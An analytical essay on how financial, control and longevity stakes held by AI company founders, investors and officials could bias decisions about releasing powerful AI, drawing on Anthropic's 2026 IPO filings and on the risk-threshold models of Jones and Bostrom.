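# Conflicts of interest among the developers and owners of transhuman-level technologies, and how they could shape outcomes

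## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

People who build or own a powerful technology usually stand to gain from it. Sometimes they must also judge, on behalf of everyone else, whether it is safe, which gives them a conflict of interest. Such conflicts are familiar in medicine, finance and politics. With technologies that could surpass or transform human abilities, the worry is that developers and owners will underrate the dangers, or see them clearly and go ahead anyway. This worry is most serious in forecasts of a singularity, in which machines or enhanced humans surpass ordinary human intelligence and change becomes very fast, because a few developers could then make choices that nobody else could reverse.

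A case from November 2026 illustrates the worry. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, went public on 19 November, and its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Five days later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a dispute inside Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and according to more than two dozen unnamed sources, many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

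In the simplest version of that dispute, a handful of executives who own shares in the company must decide whether a very capable model is safe enough to sell. Selling it brings revenue and probably raises the value of their shares. If the model turns out to be unsafe, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares. The executives may still be honest, and their judgment may be right.

Critics who point to the conflict of interest tend to make two claims. The first is that outsiders should give less weight to a yes from the executives than to the same yes from someone with nothing to gain. The second is that, over many such decisions, the technology will arrive sooner and with fewer precautions than if people without a stake had decided. One can accept the first claim and still doubt the second, because a real risk of bias is enough to justify giving the executives' yes less weight, but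 the prediction also requires the bias to be large enough to change what companies do.

### A duty and a stake

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where Dennis Thompson of Harvard University developed it in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009) gives his fuller version. A professional has a primary interest, which is the purpose of the job, such as the welfare of patients or the quality of research, and secondary interests, such as income, advancement or favours to friends. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that reasonable people believe, from experience of similar cases, creates a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. A committee of the US National Academies drew on Thompson's work and adopted nearly the same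 wording.

Most secondary interests are legitimate. Thompson notes that rules focus on money because it is easier to measure and so fairer to regulate, not because it corrupts more than other things do. MacKenzie and Cronstein's *Conflict of Interest* (2006) adds professional recognition and competition for research funding as potent influences on doctors. For someone building superhuman AI, secondary interests could also include control over other people, a place in history, or belief in a mission. A founder working on life extension might hope to live decades longer.

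On this definition, saying that someone has a conflict of interest does not accuse them of anything. A judge whose brother is the defendant has one before hearing any evidence, and still has one after a fair trial. If stock options distort a professional's judgement, Thompson calls that "the victory of the wrong interest", which is a different and worse matter, perhaps negligence or scientific misconduct. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors disclosed financial and institutional interests, shows how people can act on this distinction. RAND, a US research organisation, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the study's methods could systematically favour the conflicted parties, so nobody had to allege that the authors were biased.

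*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes a harder line. It argues that the developers of AI assistants owe their users a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act for another person's benefit, as a trustee must. On this view, a company breaches its duty of loyalty if it ties product decisions to measures of how long users stay engaged, even if no user is harmed. The paper therefore assigns blame for a situation that Thompson would call only risky. Its conclusion depends on developers being fiduciaries, a premise that most of the argument about transhuman-level technology doesn't need.

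Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the result. Undue influence is more likely when the stake is larger, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The seriousness of the result depends on the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences spread, and whether anyone independent can review the decision. By this test, a lab technician with shares in a drug company has a less severe conflict than a principal investigator with the same shares. Executives deciding on the release of a frontier AI model have a severe conflict by nearly every measure. Their discretion is especially wide because, according to Mills's sources, researchers have not found technical means of controlling the most advanced models, and without an agreed test of "safe enough", much depends on personal judgement.

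### Which technologies, and whose interests

A transhuman-level technology is one that would exceed or radically extend human abilities, most obviously superhuman AI, but also strong life extension, brain-computer interfaces and brain emulation (running a copy of a particular brain on a computer). The same reasoning about conflicts of interest applies to all of them, although the stakes differ.

Developers are the people who direct the design and testing of the technology, and owners are those with shares or votes. Employees do the work and often hold some stock, and funders pay for companies or for research about them. A founder may be all of these at once, with a large stake and the power to act on it. An engineer with stock options has a stake but little discretion. A pension fund that buys shares also has a stake, but it may have no conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, because nobody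 relies on it to judge whether the model is safe.

People with a stake also don't all think alike. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Some of the worried employees who spoke to Mills probably had shares to lose.

### Four routes from a stake to an outcome

Suppose a landlord correctly estimates the chance that old wiring in a flat will cause a fire, but puts off the repair because he keeps the money and the tenant faces the danger. This is a weighting effect, in which the decision-maker sees the risk accurately but accepts more of it because the gains are private and others share the losses. Remedies include making the landlord liable for the loss and giving the tenant a veto.

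Someone selling a car may sincerely think it is in better condition than a mechanic would. This is a belief effect, in which a person's stake distorts their estimate, often without their noticing. Liability is a much weaker remedy for this effect. Suppose a company will owe $10 million if its product fails, and the true chance of failure is 10%. The expected cost is $1 million, but managers who have convinced themselves that the chance is 1% will plan for $100,000. The managers already believe they are being careful, so appeals to conscience do not help either, and someone else has to make the estimate.

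In a reporting effect, the stake changes what people publish, test or say, whatever they privately believe. For example, a job applicant lists only the referees who will be kind. Every name is genuine, and the applicant may know exactly what the missing referees would have written. Compulsory disclosure and access for outsiders address this problem directly. They do nothing about a landlord whose tenants already know that the wiring is bad, because no information is being withheld.

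Finally, technology projects attract founders, staff and investors who already consider the risk small or the benefit large. The same selection effect occurs in motorcycle clubs, where most members thought the danger acceptable before they joined, and no one paid them to think so. Unlike in the other cases in this group, the belief comes first and leads to the stake. Taking away every share in the company would therefore leave the same people in place with the same opinions, and the only remedy is to bring in different people.

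All of this can look identical from outside. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable and said he believed that people could build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added, in a passage that appears in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He may be right, but his statement also fits other explanations. A reader might suspect that Amodei's wealth has shaped his belief, or that a person without the belief would never have founded Anthropic. A more cynical reader might think that he privately rates the danger higher than he admits, or that he rates it correctly and finds the gamble worthwhile.

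### Yampolskiy's argument

It is hard to say who first raised this issue in writing about the singularity. *Singularity principles*, an undated set of notes, lists the owners of artificial general intelligence (AI that does almost all jobs better than humans) among future dangers and raises the question of whether such oligarchs would share the wealth. This concern is about what owners will do with their power once they have it, and doesn't address whether they can judge the danger beforehand.

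In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examines why people dismiss the dangers of advanced AI and surveys their arguments, building on earlier lists by Baum and others. His list of causes begins with lack of expertise and ends with conflict of interest. He argues that AI researchers' careers, funding, reputations and stock options depend on unobstructed development. Admitting that their work may be dangerous would invite review boards, slower progress, and perhaps a moratorium or a ban, so they will find this very hard to do. Yampolskiy concludes that the conflict is "unquestionable" and that any ethics panel would flag it. He puts the burden of proof on developers to show that their systems are safe.

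Yampolskiy's historical parallels are the tobacco companies, which for years assured the public that cigarettes were harmless, and the oil companies, which rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He also quotes Upton Sinclair's line that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Sinclair describes an effect on belief, whereas an oil company that knew better was misreporting. Yampolskiy does not separate the two, although they need different remedies. His best evidence of a reporting effect is anecdotal but specific. Some senior researchers, concerned about how a paper on deliberately malevolent AI might affect the field's funding, contacted its authors.

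Yampolskiy easily shows that the conflict exists, but does much less to show how large its effects are. The tobacco and oil industries are now well known for misleading the public, but a fair test would also count industries whose reassurances turned out to be true.

Events since 2021 fit his account only in part. He thought it very difficult for people in this position to accept that their product might be unsafe or need regulation, but some AI executives have not flatly denied either possibility, even if their judgement is flawed in other ways. By late 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing of AI models, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was promoting his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models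 to improve safety*.

Some critics now make the opposite charge. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* observes that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which customers can run on their own machines, erode their lead. Strict rules could protect that lead. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, whom the article quotes, thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held" but that the commercial motive is also real. He may well be right about both. But if reassurance and alarm both count as signs of the private stake, nothing a company says could count as evidence against the claim. Anyone making the claim has to specify in advance whether they expect the stake to make companies play danger down or play it up.

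### Does a motive refute anything?

An old and correct objection to this is that pointing to a motive does not refute an argument. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Anthropic gains if the proof is valid, but that is irrelevant to whether it is valid, because other mathematicians can check it line by line.

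By contrast, when a company says that an unreleased model is safe, outsiders do not have the model or the test results, and they do not know which tests the company decided not to run. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how technology companies generate and control the data that scientists would need to assess their products, and also fund much of the research. The public is therefore relying on the company's word, and it is reasonable to ask what the company stands to gain.

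Thompson discusses a version of the same objection from doctors, who say they should be judged on their decisions and not their financial interests. He replies that many of the people a decision affects cannot judge it, and that those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Outsiders also have no reliable way to discover a doctor's motives, which the doctor may not fully know either. If a technology's failure might be irreversible, experts' ability to assess the decision afterwards offers little protection.

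People sometimes conclude more from the reply than it justifies. A conflict of interest is a reason to give a company's assurance less weight, but not to believe the opposite, because a motive isn't evidence of how dangerous the model is. The same applies to critics. Yampolskiy works on AI safety, a field whose funding and standing presumably depend on people taking the danger seriously. When he sets out an argument in full, readers can check it without considering his career.

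### What each kind of evidence could show

Filings and charters can show that a stake exists, how big it is and who has the votes, but not whether the stake has changed anyone's mind. A formal model can show what the stake would imply, such as how much risk a purely self-interested owner would accept, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption of self-interest.

An experimenter can test whether a stake biases judgement by assigning stakes at random and comparing people's estimates. Random assignment removes the selection effect, which surveys comparing company staff with outsiders cannot do. If a survey finds that AI developers are more optimistic than other people, their shares may have made them so, or their optimism may have led them to the job. Experiments have a different weakness, because the sums at stake are tiny compared with a founder's fortune. Comparisons of company-funded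 research with independent research mainly provide evidence about how a stake affects reporting, rather than judgement.

Only records of real decisions can show whether a stake has changed an outcome, but they are hard to interpret. A decision tests the claim only if the people making it knew that caution would leave them worse off. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, and he wrote of "costly delays". This could be evidence of an owner putting caution before profit, but Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Share prices move for many reasons, so one day's trading does not prove that investors welcomed the delay, but the rise leaves open whether the delay cost the owners anything.

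## Who owns what: the evidence of filings and charters

Dario Amodei held about 237 million shares after Anthropic's share offering, according to International Business Times' *Dario Amodei Net Worth*, so each $1 rise in the share price added about $237 million to his wealth. Few facts in this subject are as solid, because a US company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement showing who owns what, and people who sign a false one risk lawsuits and prosecution. Companies that have not listed publish far less, so their owners' stakes are harder to count. This is partly why Anthropic's founders appear to have the most at stake.

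### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the offering raised $81.3 billion and a separate private sale raised another $26 billion. The banks running the offering then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the public total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. The shares closed their first day at $97.17. They fell below the offer price within a week, touched $73.85 on 25 November and climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

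Headline valuations are a poor guide to these swings. WPXI put the company's value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, while CNA put it at about $1.63 trillion at the record share price, which was a quarter higher. The larger figure seems to include shares not yet issued. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports from the filing about 13.1 billion existing shares and another 2.8 billion that Anthropic may have to issue to holders of options and stock units. Convertible notes add more. Multiplying a person's shares by the share price is a safer way to track the value of their stake.

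By that method, Amodei's holding was worth about $17.5 billion at the November low and $29 billion at the December high. Before the offering, Forbes had estimated that he and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, were each worth just over $14 billion. The other five founders have almost the same number of shares. All seven sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million each before tax, which was only 1.4% of each founder's holding. They now have enough cash for almost any private want, but their wealth still depends heavily on the share price. Someone in that position might care little about another billion, or might care a good deal because wealth on this scale also buys influence and standing.

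The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated that the pledges were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price, and the offering has increased their value. Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary and revocable" in its registration statement. A founder with $23 billion who fulfills the pledge will have $4.6 billion left.

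This greatly reduces what the founders can spend on themselves, but they still have an interest in the share price. A person who means to give away $18 billion has good reasons to wish it were $30 billion, and may feel no guilt about that. Anthropic also matches shares that employees promise to charity and has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, so some charities will soon gain from a rising price too.

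Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, NPR reported, or about $44 million each on average. Early employees presumably own much more and recent ones much less. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach safety, since a cautious decision that hurts profits will also hurt the share price. That seems right, but the listing also makes it easier for some staff to resign in protest. Those who are not founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and an engineer with several million dollars in the bank can better afford to quit than one whose whole fortune is in stock they can't sell.

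### Owners who are also suppliers

After the offering, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, both without votes. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that they built these stakes from 2023 by lending money against notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. The public paid $83 a share. Neither company depends on Anthropic as the founders do. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* estimated before the listing that their stakes were worth about 5% of Amazon's market value and 4% of that of Google's parent, Alphabet.

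Both also sell Anthropic the computing power it uses to train and run Claude. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon $110 billion, Google $114.5 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It owes up to $120.5 billion more to the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). All four suppliers also build their own AI.

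Google thus gains from Claude's success as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier, but loses from it as a competitor. These conflicting interests make it hard to predict whether Google wants Anthropic to slow down. Its interest in an industry-wide slowdown is clearer, because it would lose in all three roles.

The contracts also give Anthropic a financial stake of its own, which would remain even if all seven founders gave away their shares. Its 10 November filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue over the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Most customers pay for what they use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, a mismatch that Anthropic listed among its risks,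 as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. If the company holds back a model for six months, its income may drop while its fixed costs continue.

Anthropic can afford a delay for now. It held about $112 billion in cash at the end of June and expected almost $85 billion from the offering and private sale, enough to cover that year's commitments more than twice over. It might not be able to afford a delay in 2029 if revenue has stopped growing.

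### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

Anthropic disclosed the danger of advanced AI to the people buying its shares. Risk factors take up 93 of its filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

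But a list of risk factors is weak evidence of what managers believe. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A company that has named a danger is also harder to sue for concealing it, and the form doesn't require it to say how likely the danger is. Readers have therefore drawn opposite conclusions from the same pages. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Critics whom WPXI describes suspect Anthropic of dwelling on catastrophe because it presents itself as the solution.

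A passage about insurance is more informative than any of the warnings. In a document with legal force, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover it. Presumably Anthropic could not pay for such harm either, and its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so other people would bear the rest. A weighting effect can arise in this situation.

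On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anyone who buys the shares on those terms is betting that self-improving AI, which is central to most singularity forecasts, will arrive fairly soon.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic has this duty because it is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The directors have no formula for how much weight to give each interest. A trust chooses most of them, and Anthropic intends its trustees to be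 "financially disinterested". The special share that gives the founders 50.1% of general votes carries no right to profits, but this makes little difference because the people who control that share own billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity. When it created a commercial arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors, and promised everything above the cap to the non-profit. The cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, which is roughly what would happen if it built superhuman AI and kept control of it. In that case, the cap would have greatly reduced the owners' private stake.

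In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. New fundraising can dilute these stakes, although Stokel-Walker still gave the foundation's as 26% in November 2026.

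The charity that controls OpenAI has a large financial interest in the company, whereas the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors has no financial interest in Anthropic. OpenAI's arrangement has some merit, because a charity can do a great deal of good with valuable shares. But the charity's directors know that a costly delay would also shrink its budget. Many of them also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

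Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing but does not plan one before 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. There is therefore no public prospectus yet to show whether he still owns none. He does have interests elsewhere that AI could make more valuable, including Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million by 2021 and which would benefit from data centres' demand for electricity.

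If Altman still owns no shares, one of these two companies has a chief executive with a stake of more than $20 billion in its success, and the other has one with no direct financial stake. Yet both have rapidly built more powerful models while their chief executives called for caution, so money can hardly be the whole explanation. Control and a place in history may motivate people as strongly as shares do, or competition may leave either man little choice. Two companies are far too few to tell, particularly as each is reacting to the other. Anthropic's founders offer a slightly cleaner comparison because their holdings are nearly equal, so the size of their stakes would not explain a disagreement among them about whether a model is safe.

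### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google and Meta went public long before the AI boom, and both earn most of their money from advertising. Releasing a model late should therefore cost their owners proportionately less than it would cost Anthropic's. But if those owners believe that a rival's AI will take their users, the whole company is at stake. The policy researcher Gill Whitehead observed in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that the founders of Google and Meta kept voting control while owning a minority of the shares, an arrangement SpaceX has since adopted.

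SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, before going public in June 2026 at a value of about $1.75 trillion. Musk and other SpaceX insiders hold shares with ten votes each. At full capacity, SpaceX will receive some $37 billion a year from Anthropic, whose Claude models are among Grok's main competitors. Musk therefore has reason to want Grok to win Claude's customers, but also to want Anthropic to keep paying SpaceX.

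### Longevity, brain implants and embryos

Some of the same people and companies own stakes in businesses developing other technologies that might transform human abilities. Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes implants that let people control computers with their brains. Altman told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that he had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. He also co-founded Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI, which he runs, invested in Merge Labs in January 2026, creating an ordinary conflict of interest. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Calico, a laboratory for research on ageing that Google set up in 2013.

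Embryo-selection companies read the DNA of embryos from fertility treatment to estimate each one's risk of disease, and sometimes to predict other traits, so that parents can choose among them. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has invested in one such company, Orchid, and co-founded NewLimit, which tries to reverse ageing in cells. Founders Fund, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel, has backed SpaceX, OpenAI, Neuralink and the embryo-testing company Nucleus Genomics.

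Investing in several fields should make a delay in AI easier to accept, but only if the other fields don't depend on AI. If advanced AI speeds up medical research, a delay in AI also delays the longevity companies, and their investors may lose years of life as well as money. The loss is greatest for those who are already old or ill, because they are less likely to live long enough to receive a treatment that arrives ten years late.

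Outsiders know of these investments mainly from interviews and announcements, which are rarely updated, so Altman may have increased or sold his stake in Retro since 2023. Founders' hopes and beliefs are even harder to trace, because no regulator asks founders to declare them. Amodei moved from physics to biology after his father died of hepatitis C in 2006, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. At Anthropic's listing, he said that powerful AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", as Mint's *Anthropic IPO jackpot!* (2026) reported. It would be presumptuous to claim that his father's death explains this belief. But a person who expects cures on that scale has a strong reason to hurry, regardless of any shares they own.

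### Officials with holdings

Some government officials also have financial stakes in AI, though governments are supposed to supply the disinterested judgement that companies lack. The best-documented American case is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining a partner in his firm, Craft Ventures. US law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, unless the government judges the interest too small to threaten their integrity and grants a waiver. Sacks and his firm sold many holdings, and the White House granted him waivers for others. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 remaining investments with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's conclusions.

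The figure of 449 counts companies, but it doesn't measure how much money Sacks had in them or whether his advice would have changed their value. A single large holding in one AI developer could have created a worse conflict than all 449.

### The stakes side by side

The table includes people who argue for caution, because they have interests as well.

| Party | Financial stake | Control | Survival or longevity | Reputation or mission |
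|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | About 237 million shares each; non-binding pledge to give away 80% | 50.1% of general votes | Amodei hopes for very fast medical progress | Founded the company to make AI safer |
| Anthropic's employees | An estimated $232 billion in total | Votes on a few limited matters | Same as the public's | Many joined a company known for caution |
| Anthropic's trustees | None, by design | Choose a majority of directors | Same as the public's | Personal standing; the company's public purpose |
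| Amazon and Google | 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, plus supply contracts | No votes in Anthropic | Google's parent owns Calico | Standing as AI developers in their own right |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints OpenAI's directors | None as an institution | Charitable mission to benefit humanity |
| Sam Altman | No OpenAI equity, by his account in 2023; outside investments | Chief executive | Retro Biosciences and Merge Labs | Place in history as the head of OpenAI |
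| Elon Musk | Large holding in SpaceX, which includes xAI | Majority of votes in SpaceX | Neuralink | Long-declared aim of settling Mars |
| AI safety researchers and critics | Salaries and grants; some own shares in AI companies | Little or none | Same as the public's | Credibility if the danger proves real |

### Stakes that pull towards caution

Some private stakes encourage caution. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety, so a disaster would damage its appeal to them. According to Boston 25 News, it also warned investors that a serious accident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its own business. That risk gives every developer a selfish reason to want its competitors to be careful. The threat of lawsuits also encourages caution, at least about accidents small enough for a company to pay for and survive. It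 would do very little to deter the uninsurable catastrophe described in Anthropic's filing, because a bankrupt company pays the same whether it has harmed a million people or a billion.

If AI kills everyone, it kills the shareholders too, so even a purely selfish founder would refuse some gambles. But many of the disasters in the prospectus, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or an engineered disease, could kill a great many people without killing the founders, who can afford better protection than most. Fear for their own lives gives owners much less reason to prevent these disasters.

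## Models of a single decider: how much risk would self-interest accept?

Suppose the owner of an AI company must either launch a powerful new system or abandon it for good. She will have ten times what she has now if it works, but she will die if it goes wrong. She knows the probability of disaster and cares only about herself. What is the highest probability she would accept?

Let V be the value of what someone already has, g the fraction that success would add to it, and p the probability of catastrophe. Launching has an expected value of (1 − p)(1 + g)V, while abandoning the project leaves the person with V. Launching is therefore the better bet whenever (1 − p)(1 + g) is more than 1, or in other words when

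p < g/(1 + g)

The right-hand side is the person's risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. The owner would gain nine times what she has, so her g is 9 and her threshold is 90%. A bystander whose life would improve by 10% through cheaper goods and better medicine has a g of 0.1 and a threshold of about 9%.

If both believe that the danger is 30%, the owner will launch and the bystander would have refused. They disagree entirely because they weigh the outcomes differently, not because either is wrong about the danger. More accurate information would end the disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 9% or above 90%.

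Safety research can even leave the bystander worse off. At a danger of 95%, the owner abandons the system for purely selfish reasons. If researchers then reduce the danger to 80%, she launches it, and the bystander faces an 80% chance of death from a system that would otherwise not have run.

The rule doesn't account for the possibility that the owner's stake might distort her estimate of p, or that a rival might launch if she doesn't. It also assumes that a fortune ten times as large is ten times as valuable to her, which hardly anyone believes.

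### Money matters less to people who have it

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; journal version 2024), models the trade-off between faster economic growth and the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones starts from standard American estimates of the value of a life, which put a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what the average American consumes in a year.

Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and the average American is at 6, infinite wealth would take that American only to 7. Someone who spends $40 million a year, a thousand times the average, is already at 6.999. A 4% return on $1 billion would pay for that spending.

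The table uses these assumptions to work out the highest risk of death that each person would accept for a tenfold increase in consumption.

| How extra money loses its value | Average American | Someone who spends 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its full value (γ = 0) | 90% | 90% |
| Each doubling adds the same (γ = 1) | 28% | 15% |
| Well-being has a ceiling (γ = 2) | 13% | 0.013%, or about 1 in 7,800 |

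Jones does not calculate the billionaire's case, but he concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to take such gambles. His results are for society as a whole, and they vary just as sharply. In one version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. If γ is 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one in three chance of killing everyone. If γ is 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it is best never to start.

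He also considers an extreme singularity scenario, in which AI makes consumption infinite overnight. With a γ of 2, society should accept at most a 7.1% risk to get it, and with a γ of 3, at most 2.6%. Economists commonly assume that γ is above 1, although a single value may not describe both a nurse's choices and a billionaire's.

If it does, wanting money for personal use poorly explains what AI founders do. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and he is still building it. A billionaire with a γ of 2 who wanted only to consume more would refuse a gamble hundreds of times safer than that. Amodei may accept the risk partly because he thinks others would build AI anyway, so that his own company adds much less to the danger. He may also want things whose value to him falls more slowly, as he gets more of them, than the value of houses and yachts does.

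The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks Amodei is probably driven "more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives". This is one critic's inference from an essay, but it fits the arithmetic. More money adds little to a billionaire's life, while bringing superhuman AI safely into the world, or having power over the course of history, would be something new.

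Philanthropy also changes the calculation. A founder who plans to give away most of his fortune may think the second $10 billion would save about as many lives as the first, which puts him back on the top line of the table. But if he counts the lives his donations would save, he should also count the lives his product endangers. The same applies to a founder with a mission.

No one can measure how much glory or a mission is worth to a particular person. The rule can justify almost any gamble after the fact if g is large enough, so a founder's decision to go ahead doesn't reveal which motive led to it.

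### A prize that money cannot yet buy

Most of this reasoning does not apply when the private stake is longer life, because even a billionaire cannot buy a second century of life today. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk in Jones's model would rise from 4.9% to 29% for a γ of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for a γ of 3. He explains that longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both affect how many years people live.

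The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His earlier work did much to spread concern about human extinction from AI, so the paper surprised many of his readers. It considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the rest will die within decades unless medicine improves radically. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

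In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The rule is the same as the owner's, with g equal to 34 (a gain of 1,360 years divided by the initial 40).

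The general version also allows for changes in how good life is. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

If life also becomes twice as good, the threshold rises from 97% to almost 99%. If AI adds only 20 years, the threshold is 33% if quality stays the same and 67% if it doubles. Even for this modest improvement, someone concerned only with their own prospects would accept a gamble that most people would consider insane.

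Bostrom writes that his paper "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In a footnote, he mentions "glory, profit, influence" as reasons some people might want to hurry, but he does not model them.

### Now, later or never

The 97% figure is also easy to misread because it assumes that the only alternative is never launching. A patient who would accept a 97% risk from surgery today would still be foolish to take it if a much safer operation were coming in a few years.

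Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the danger is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the danger is 19%. After that, another year of safety work would reduce the danger by less than two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the 2.5% chance of dying during the year. Being able to wait therefore lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 19%.

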